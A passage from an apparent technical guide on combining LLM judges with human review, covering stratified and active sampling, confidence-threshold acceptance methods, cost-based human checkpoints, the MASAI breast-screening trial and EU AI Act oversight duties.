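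Stratified PPI helps most when the judge makes different errors in different groups. Fisch and colleagues simulated a judge with one bias on half of the outputs and another on the rest. PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone, because a single correction suited neither half, while stratified PPI gave much narrower intervals. They also proved that, in large samples, stratified PPI is never less precise than PPI++ when people review the same share of each group. The two are equally precise only if neither the average human label nor the average judge score varies between groups.

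On a dataset of machine-written summaries, stratified PPI with 300 human ratings gave an interval about as narrow as a simple random sample of 600 human ratings would have given without a judge. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that much of this gain comes from stratified sampling itself, which needs no correction formula.

### Reviewing more where the judge is weak

People don't need to review every group of outputs at the same rate. Kim considers 1,000 outputs in two equal groups and asks how many reviews would match the precision of 200 human labels alone. The judge's scores explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in one group and 30% in the other. The fewest reviews that would suffice is 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second.

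Kim contrasts this with a design that reviews 150 outputs in one group and 45 in the other, or 195 in total, but few evaluators would concentrate their reviews where the judge is best. A fairer comparison is with reviewing both groups at the same rate, which by Kim's formula would take about 102 reviews. The optimal design needs about 8% fewer. In the cases Kim studied, the reduction was never more than 12.9%, and it was only just over 2% when the judge explained 60% of the variance in one group and 30% in the other.

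The gain is small because the best review rate rises only with the square root of the variance that the judge leaves unexplained. In the example, the second group has 3.5 times as much unexplained variance, but its best review rate is only about 1.9 times as high. Kim's formula also assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. Unequal rates can save more when people agree that nearly everything in one group is bad, since a few labels can establish that.

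### Active sampling

Active sampling gives each output its own inclusion probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the best probabilities in the same study as the fixed cost-optimal review rate. Let u be the judge's expected squared error on an output, which for pass/fail verdicts is the chance that the verdict is wrong. The output then adds u/π to the variance. For a given number of reviews, the total is lowest when

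π is proportional to √u

Outputs whose probability would exceed 1 always go to a person.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 4% of 900 easy answers and 36% of 100 hard ones, and the pharmacist can review 100. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so she should review hard answers at three times the rate of easy ones, or 25 hard and 75 easy. Compared with reviewing 10% of each, this cuts the variance due to the judge's errors by 22%. Reviewing in proportion to u itself would mean 50 hard and 50 easy answers and would be no better than the uniform rate. It reduces the noise from hard answers but gives too much weight to each of the few easy ones she reads.

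Evaluators don't know u in advance. If the judge gives a probability g that an output is good, they often use g(1 − g) in its place, which is highest when g is 0.5.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested active sampling on Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Their "strong rater" was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person, and the weaker judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. Active sampling reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed without the Gemma judge. The 60% saving was therefore in calls to a larger model, and it doesn't show how many human reviews a judge can replace.

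Their test on AttributedQA did use human labels. Active sampling again beat using only the expensive ratings, but on both datasets it was only slightly better than reviewing a fixed share at random. Most of the benefit came from having a cheap judge rather than from choosing which outputs to check. Active sampling had a larger advantage when the researchers kept only the Arena comparisons with the highest and lowest predicted uncertainty, where the budget needed was about 50%.

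An ideal version that knew the judge's actual errors often did far better. The main limit was therefore the poor estimates of u.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

Bad uncertainty estimates can make active sampling worse than sampling at a uniform rate. Liu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities to decide how to divide 250 labels among the score groups. This reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

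In the worst case, the judge gave every answer in the top score group a probability near 1 of being good, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. People accepted only 77% of those answers, so the group varied too much to measure with five labels. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme helped in 20 of 27 tests, mostly by bringing the groups closer to being labeled at the same rate.

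An evaluator can instead use the human labels to learn how far to trust the judge's confidence. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) call their version confidence-driven inference. They asked GPT-4o to label each text and state the probability that its label was correct. As human labels came in, they trained a second model to predict GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence. They used the square root of that prediction to set each text's probability of being selected for human labeling.

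On five questions about politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than human review alone. With 500 labels, it raised the effective sample size by 30% to 319%, while a non-adaptive method ranged from a 17% loss to a 61% gain. The comparison favors active sampling, because the new method also tuned λ as PPI++ does, while the non-adaptive method was plain PPI. The largest gains were also for relationships between variables. Simple averages matter most in AI evaluation, and for these the new method gained 30% against the non-adaptive method's 21% for the share of left-leaning articles, and 64% against 61% for right-leaning ones. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs.

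Gligorić and colleagues warn that badly chosen sampling probabilities can make the estimate worse than using human labels alone. Choosing λ well limits the damage from bad judge scores, but not from reviewing the wrong outputs. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) offers some protection by mixing the active probabilities with a uniform rate and estimating the best mix. If that estimate is good, the result is at least as precise as with uniform or active sampling alone.

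Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to AttributedQA with a budget of about 250 labels. It had a lower error than a uniform version of the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat simple stratified sampling by judge score for only 4. A non-robust active method beat stratified sampling for 7.

Using a pilot to allocate the remaining labels can also skew a group's average. If the pilot labels in one group happen to be identical, the evaluator may assign few further reviews to that group, and the pilot labels then dominate its average. One such design reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. It improved on the fixed allocation in only one of the eight preference tests.

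Better estimates of individual systems do not guarantee a better ranking. With 100 labels per system, allocating reviews based on the judge's uncertainty led to the wrong winner in 14% of trials, compared with 10% for equal rates. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with equal rates within score groups and a weighted human average. An evaluator needs evidence from similar data before using a more complicated method.

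### Accepting verdicts with a guarantee

The designs above estimate an average, but sometimes the evaluator needs a verdict on each output and wants to use the judge's verdicts where they are reliable. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set a confidence threshold for accepting the judge's verdicts, which limits how often the accepted ones disagree with people.

The evaluator chooses α, the share of accepted verdicts that may disagree with people, and δ, the acceptable chance of missing that target. Suppose both are 10%. People label a random calibration set of 500 outputs, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each. The evaluator then works through these steps:

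1. Set a high threshold and accept only the verdicts with at least that much confidence.
2. Count how many accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate that would still produce so few disagreements at least 10% of the time. The binomial distribution gives this bound exactly.
4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

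The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 220 | 18 | 8.2% | 11.1% |

The evaluator would choose 0.90. At 0.85, the observed rate is still below 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be above it. The starting threshold must accept at least 22 verdicts, because even 21 agreements out of 21 leave the bound above 10%. The fixed order also matters, because an evaluator who tried every threshold and kept the lowest one that passed would sometimes choose one that had passed by luck.

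The method accepts more verdicts when the confidence score separates right verdicts from wrong ones well. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 was overconfident, whether they used its internal probabilities or asked it to state its confidence. They got better confidence scores by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the probabilities. They call these prompts simulated annotators.

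"Trust or Escalate" also saved money by starting with a cheap judge and escalating doubtful cases to stronger ones. If the strongest model is also unsure, it gives no verdict, and an evaluator could send the output to a person.

The table shows results for pairs of summaries with a 90% agreement target, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Verdicts accepted | Splits that met the target |
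|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Basing the threshold on the upper bound instead of the observed rate nearly doubled the success rate, and almost as many verdicts were accepted. On Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all comparisons, the method met an 85% agreement target in 91% of splits and accepted 63% of verdicts. GPT-4 made fewer than a fifth of the accepted verdicts.

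The comparisons without a verdict were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on these, compared with 90% on the accepted comparisons. An evaluator who sends the comparisons without a verdict to people may therefore need more than one reviewer for each.

### Later methods: SCOPE and margin-adaptive ranking

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept more verdicts by offering a weaker guarantee. Their rule chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which

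disagreements ≤ α × accepted verdicts − 1

in the calibration set. In the example above, the 0.85 threshold has 18 disagreements among 220 accepted verdicts, and the rule allows 21, so SCOPE would accept it. Jung and colleagues' method promises that at least 90% of calibration sets will produce a threshold that meets the target. SCOPE limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets, so a particular set may produce a threshold that is too generous.

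SCOPE measures confidence by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first but 15% when A comes second, the average is 55%, and the judge will probably abstain. This takes two calls to the judge, while the simulated annotators take five.

With the error limit set at 10%, SCOPE's accepted verdicts had an average error of 9.7% to 9.9% on three sets of human preferences. SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. An average so close to the limit suggests that the error exceeded 10% on many individual splits. Badshah and colleagues also left out ties, which probably made the task easier.

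Jung and colleagues assume that disagreement generally falls as confidence rises, but *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this did not always hold for GPT-4, even with simulated annotators. Testing thresholds in a fixed order should still limit the average error, but a cluster of confident mistakes can end the search early, so the evaluator accepts few verdicts or none.

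Jin and colleagues train a small neural network to produce a better confidence score. It takes the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples and learns to rank verdicts that people agree with above the others, by a margin that training also adjusts. They report that this met the target more often across several datasets and judges, while accepting a competitive share of verdicts. The method can require many calls, though, because the judge must score each output with every set of examples. With five simulated annotators and five examples each, that would be 155 calls per output.

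### The limits of the guarantee

These guarantees apply only to the average disagreement among accepted verdicts on outputs from the same population as the calibration set, not to any single verdict or kind of output. If the pharmacy chain accepts 5,000 verdicts with a 10% limit, up to 500 of them may be wrong. The guarantee would still hold if those included all 200 verdicts on children's doses.

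As with PPI, the guarantee no longer holds when the population of outputs changes. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, but the theory doesn't ensure that it will after other changes.

The evaluator can't measure overall quality from accepted verdicts alone, because they over-represent easy cases. The pharmacist should therefore also blindly review a random sample of the accepted outputs. With 100 such reviews, she would probably notice if disagreement had risen from 10% to 25%. Sampling also gives every accepted output a chance of being reviewed, so the evaluator can combine the sample with the human labels on the remaining outputs to estimate the assistant's overall quality.

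## Human checkpoints where errors are costly

A human checkpoint is a point in the pipeline where nothing proceeds until a person has decided. Reviewing a random 200 of the pharmacy chain's 10,000 monthly answers can measure the assistant's overall quality, but if 50 of the 10,000 are dangerous, the pharmacist will read about one of them and customers will receive the rest. A checkpoint has to catch each dangerous answer before a customer acts on it.

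Other checkpoints can block a release. Before the chain launches a new version of its assistant, someone can read a sample of its answers and refuse to launch it. A sample is enough here because the decision is about the whole version, as long as the chain decides beforehand how many errors would stop the launch.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the judge passes an answer. Let e be the chance that the pass is wrong, L the cost of an error that reaches a customer, c the cost of a review and d the share of errors that reviewers catch. Releasing the answer unread has an expected cost of e × L. Reviewing it costs c, and the errors that reviewers miss cost another e × (1 − d) × L. Review is therefore cheaper when

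e × d × L > c

If a review costs $5, an error costs $1,000 and the pharmacist catches 70% of errors, the pharmacist should read any answer on which the judge's chance of being wrong is more than 5/(0.7 × 1,000), or about 0.7%.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule for AI agents that must either act or ask a person. The agent should act only if its confidence is at least 1 − c/L, which is 99.5% here. The rule assumes the person is always right, so it overstates the value of review.

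Reviewers also make new mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) replaces the catch rate with r, the error rate that remains after review, so review is worthwhile when e > r + c/L. If r is 0.3%, the threshold in the example is 0.8%. If reviewers leave more errors than the judge does, even free review does harm. If the pharmacist wrongly blocks 5% of good answers at a cost of $20 each, every review effectively costs about $6, and the threshold in the first formula rises to almost 0.9%.

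The threshold depends on the cost of an error, so one confidence threshold won't suit every kind of answer. Suppose the chain's answers fall into three categories:

| Question about | Judge's error rate on passes | Catch rate | Cost of an error | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 2% | 90% | $10 | $0.18 |
| Common adult medicines | 0.4% | 70% | $1,000 | $2.80 |
| Children's doses | 1% | 70% | $20,000 | $140 |

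At $5 a review, only the children's doses are worth reviewing in full, although the judge makes more mistakes about opening hours.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that teams with a fixed review budget should prioritize answers by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix them, how much harm they would do and what the review costs. For example, a pharmacist reading a transcript can correct a wrong dose but can't tell whether the customer misread the label on the bottle. In the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as ranking by review value on one measure when people reviewed 20% of answers, but it left more risk after review. This difference depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

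The formula also works for releases. Having people read 400 of a new version's answers might cost $2,000 and expose 70% of bad versions. If a bad launch would cost $100,000, the review is worth doing when the chance that the judge has passed a bad version is above about 3%.

### Why a very low error rate is hard to verify

To skip review of a category, the chain needs evidence that the judge's error rate there is below 0.7%. By the rule of three, that takes about 420 reviews of passed answers with no errors found, or 600 if the pharmacist catches only 70% of errors.

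Even a judge whose error rate is below the threshold will usually fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, a reviewer who catches every error has only a 12% chance of finding no errors in 420 answers. Once she finds some, she needs a much larger sample to show that the rate is below the threshold. With 22 errors in 4,400 answers, the 95% upper limit is just below 0.71%, and reviewing that many answers would cost $22,000.

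A low average error rate can also hide a group of answers with a much higher one. An overall rate of 0.5% could mean 0.1% on nine-tenths of the answers and 4.1% on the rest, which would be well worth reviewing. The judge's stated confidence could separate the two groups only if it reliably distinguished about 96% accuracy from 99.9%. The confidence guarantees described earlier allowed error rates of 10% or 15%, well above the rate in either group.

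When errors are very serious, having people review every case in a category is often more sensible than trying to prove that the judge is safe enough.

### Building a checkpoint

The pharmacy chain can start by listing the categories that a person always reviews, such as children's doses, pregnancy and suspected overdoses. A simple rule based on the customer's question should assign the category, because a judge that misunderstands an answer may also misjudge its importance. The need for human review depends on the criterion being scored as much as on the topic. Kim notes that the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 in the study of empathic communication described earlier, so a judge could handle some criteria alone but not others.

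Outside those categories, the chain sends an answer to the pharmacist if the judge fails it or if the answer's chance of error exceeds the threshold for that kind of question. The chain holds the answer until she decides. She gives her verdict before seeing the judge's, because the anchoring experiments showed that seeing it first could bias hers.

Some dangerous answers will still get past the judge. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous, the judge flags 80 of them and the pharmacist catches 70% of the dangerous ones she sees. She stops 56 and misses 24, so 44 reach customers, including the 20 that the judge didn't flag. A more careful pharmacist would not reduce those 20, because she never sees them. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which studies a model that screens the work of other AI agents, gives a formula for the share of outputs in this unseen group, which is the share of outputs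 that are bad multiplied by the share of bad outputs that the screener misses.

The chain therefore also needs random audits of answers that the judge passed. Auditing 2% of them will rarely catch a particular dangerous answer, but it can reveal that the judge has become less reliable. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an audit rate that rises as evidence of trouble accumulates:

audit rate = floor + (1 − floor) × evidence/alarm level

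The fraction can't exceed 1. With a floor of 2%, evidence halfway to the alarm level raises the audit rate to 51%. The evidence comes from past audits rather than the judge's scores, because a judge won't lower its scores for a new kind of error it can't recognize. Each output's chance of selection is still known in advance, which keeps the statistics valid. The auditor in *Who Drifted* is a stronger model, but the same rule could set the rate of human audits.

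For the most dangerous categories, two people read each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. At least one person on duty must have the authority to stop the assistant without asking the product team. The chain should set a limit in advance, such as two confirmed dangerous answers in a week, at which that person has to stop the assistant.

The chain records the judge's verdict, each reader's first verdict, the final decision and the reason for it. If a reader overrules the judge because "the maximum dose is wrong for this weight", someone can check that reason later. Confirmed errors are also realistic test cases for reviewers.

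### Two readers and their shared mistakes

As with the two vetoes described earlier, two readers who each miss 20% of dangerous answers jointly miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent. If the second reader always follows the first, they jointly miss 20%. In between, with a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint rate is

0.04 + 0.16ρ

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, so half the benefit of the second reader disappears.

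Under the escalation rule, if a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $1,000, a second independent reader who catches another 16% of all errors is worth paying for when more than about 3% of answers are dangerous. If the two readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 6%. A second reader who only follows the first catches no additional errors, so is never worth paying for.

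The 4% figure also assumes that either reader alone can block an answer. If an adjudicator decides when the readers disagree, some of the gain is lost. For 32% of dangerous answers, one reader catches the danger and the other misses it. If the adjudicator wrongly releases a fifth of those, the overall miss rate is 4% + 0.2 × 32%, or 10.4%.

Adjudicators have a hard job because most disagreements are false alarms. Suppose the two readers see 1,000 answers, ten of them dangerous, and each wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. They will disagree on about 97 answers, of which three are dangerous. An adjudicator who gets used to releasing answers may release those three too. The chain could reduce this risk by letting either reader veto an answer for any error on a fixed list and sending only the other disagreements to adjudication.

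### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The best evidence on using a machine's score to assign human readers comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which mammograms need two readers. The score came from Transpara, which is an image classifier trained on mammograms, not a language-model judge.

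*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. A radiologist read every mammogram, and a second also read the roughly one in ten that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images, but radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the image without them. They could see the risk score from the start.

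Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not find them and before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
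| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, without a significant increase in false positives. The ratio of interval cancer rates with and without AI support was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

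The trial tested the triage and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A language-model judge that only decided whether each item needed one reader or two might save work without finding more errors.

The MASAI trial itself had a checkpoint. After about 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked whether AI-supported screening was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women, the minimum they had set for safety. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that it was finding 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued.

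Their paper also suggests that the second reader adds less than the independence formula would predict. In a meta-analysis it cites, double reading found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Applied to MASAI's control group, that difference would mean one reader misses about 33% of cancers and two miss 26%. If their misses were independent, two readers would miss only 11%. This calculation is rough because it combines different screening programmes, but the gap is large. Some cancers are invisible on the mammogram or grow after it, so no number of readers would find them. In the region where the trial took place, the second reader also sees the first reader's assessment.

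*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The same design would suit a language-model judge, which could then add to what reviewers find without influencing their first reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers in that trial as two radiologists, within the trial's margin. The review pools ScreenTrustCAD with MASAI and a Korean study but advises against using the pooled figure, because the three studies addressed different questions.

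### Workload, rare errors and seeded tests

Even a large cut in readings may free up little time overall. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that reading screening mammograms took about 9% of radiologists' working time at Norway's breast centres. Cutting that by 44% would free about 4% of their time.

A checkpoint can also give people too much to read. If a review takes four minutes, 2,000 escalated answers a month take 133 hours, most of a full-time job. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that overburdened reviewers tend to rubber-stamp the machine's proposal. Escalating more answers can then mean catching fewer errors. Suppose 500 escalated answers contain 15 errors and the pharmacist catches 70% of them, or about ten. If the chain lowers its threshold, she might get 1,000 answers containing 20 errors. If the rush halves her catch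 rate, she will catch only seven.

Reading times can show where reviewers pay less attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in a German screening programme spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, and 99 seconds when the software's safety net flagged their reading. The shorter times may be a sensible response to easy images or a sign that the "normal" tag made radiologists less careful. Reading times alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so it helps to know how many errors reviewers miss.

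People do miss rare errors that are visible. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous screening mammogram. In MASAI's control group, screening found only about five cancers per 1,000 women, so a radiologist could read hundreds of normal images between cancers. A pharmacist looking for dangerous answers faces the same problem.

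A direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to hide known bad outputs, called seeded errors, among the real ones. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The pharmacy chain could add 50 dangerous answers from its records to the pharmacist's queue over several months, with software removing them before they reach a customer. If she catches 35, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. Across that range, the threshold in the escalation rule varies only from about 0.6% to 0.9%. The judge's error rate is usually a much larger source of uncertainty.

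Seeded errors can make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. If the seeds are more obvious than real errors, the measured catch rate will be too high. If there are too many, reviewers may become more alert than usual. For example, when 1% of real answers are dangerous, adding 5% of seeded ones makes dangerous answers about six times as common. Seeded errors also can't show how often real errors occur, because the evaluator chose their number. *Jev-LiteMAS* makes this point about artificially injected errors and takes the real error rate from natural workflows instead.

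### Language-model judges in real decisions

Comparable trials of language-model judges seem rare. Content moderation is a fairly close parallel, because a wrong decision can leave harmful material online or remove legitimate speech. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a moderation system in which a language model classifies each item and a second model estimates the chance that the classification is right. The system accepts the classification if that chance is high enough; otherwise, a person decides. The threshold depends on the cost of an undetected error and the cost of review, which the researchers calculate from reviewers' time and hourly pay.

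The calculation assumes that a person corrects every wrong verdict that reaches them. If reviewers corrected only 70%, the benefit of each justified escalation would fall by 30% before subtracting the cost of review, and the best threshold would send fewer items to people.

Medical evidence shows that pairing a person with a language model does not reliably combine their strengths. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial tested diagnostic advice, so it doesn't directly measure how well doctors would check a language-model judge's verdicts.

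### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of some automated scoring. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

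For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, Article 14 prohibits acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Article 14 doesn't require two reviewers for other high-risk systems.

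These duties have not started yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the new date as 2 August 2028.

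Annex III includes systems that score or assess people in several settings:

- learning outcomes, admissions and suitable levels of education
- job candidates and workers' performance
- creditworthiness, except systems for detecting financial fraud
- eligibility for public benefits and services
- risk and pricing for life and health insurance
- emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients

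A judge that grades students may be on this list, but one that only compares chatbots for a development team is not. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page classifies AI grading as high-risk if the work counts towards a final evaluation, even when the system only proposes grades. By contrast, a tool that looks for unusual patterns in teachers' past grades and refers them to a human assessor can qualify for an exemption. The two tools may therefore face different rules even if they use the same model.

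Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so a company can't avoid these rules by adding a reviewer. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification.

### Fewer errors, or someone to blame?

A checkpoint may give a company someone to blame without making its product safer. Suppose the pharmacist has to approve hundreds of answers a day, each shown with the judge's "pass". She rarely finds an error and can't slow the queue. When a dangerous answer gets through, the company can say that a qualified person checked it, because the record includes her approval but not the names of the people who chose the workload, the display and the threshold.

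Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a similar mismatch in the law. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on reviewers' motivation and the organization they work in, which the provider may not control. The Act separately requires the organization using the system to appoint competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether awareness is enough and suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. They also expect enforcement to be difficult, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a machine often requires knowing what the right decision was.

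The available evidence supports their doubts about awareness. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. A warning on the pharmacist's screen would probably help even less than that training.

The objection does not apply to every checkpoint. In the MASAI trial, AI triage combined with human reading found more cancers than two radiologists working without AI. The trial's results are persuasive because the researchers randomly assigned women to the two groups and followed them long enough to count many of the cancers that screening had missed. A company that claims its checkpoint works should also measure the errors that get through.

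The most direct test would compare the rate of dangerous errors with and without the checkpoint. The chain can run it safely by recording which answers each process would release and having experts examine them all before customers see them. The test would be expensive, because detecting a fall in dangerous answers from 0.5% to 0.25% with 80% probability takes about 9,400 answers in each group.

The chain could run a cheaper test by seeding wrong answers that the judge had passed and randomly showing or hiding the judge's verdict. If the pharmacist catches 70% of the errors when the verdict is hidden and 40% when it is visible, showing the verdict is causing many of the misses. A low override rate alone can't show this, because reviewers also make few changes when the judge is usually right.

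The chain should also track how many good answers reviewers block, how catch rates change with the number of answers per shift, and how long it takes to stop the assistant after someone finds a serious error. If catch rates fall whenever the queue grows, managers should shorten the queue or add staff. If a reviewer asks to stop the assistant and the product team keeps it running, the record should name the person who refused.
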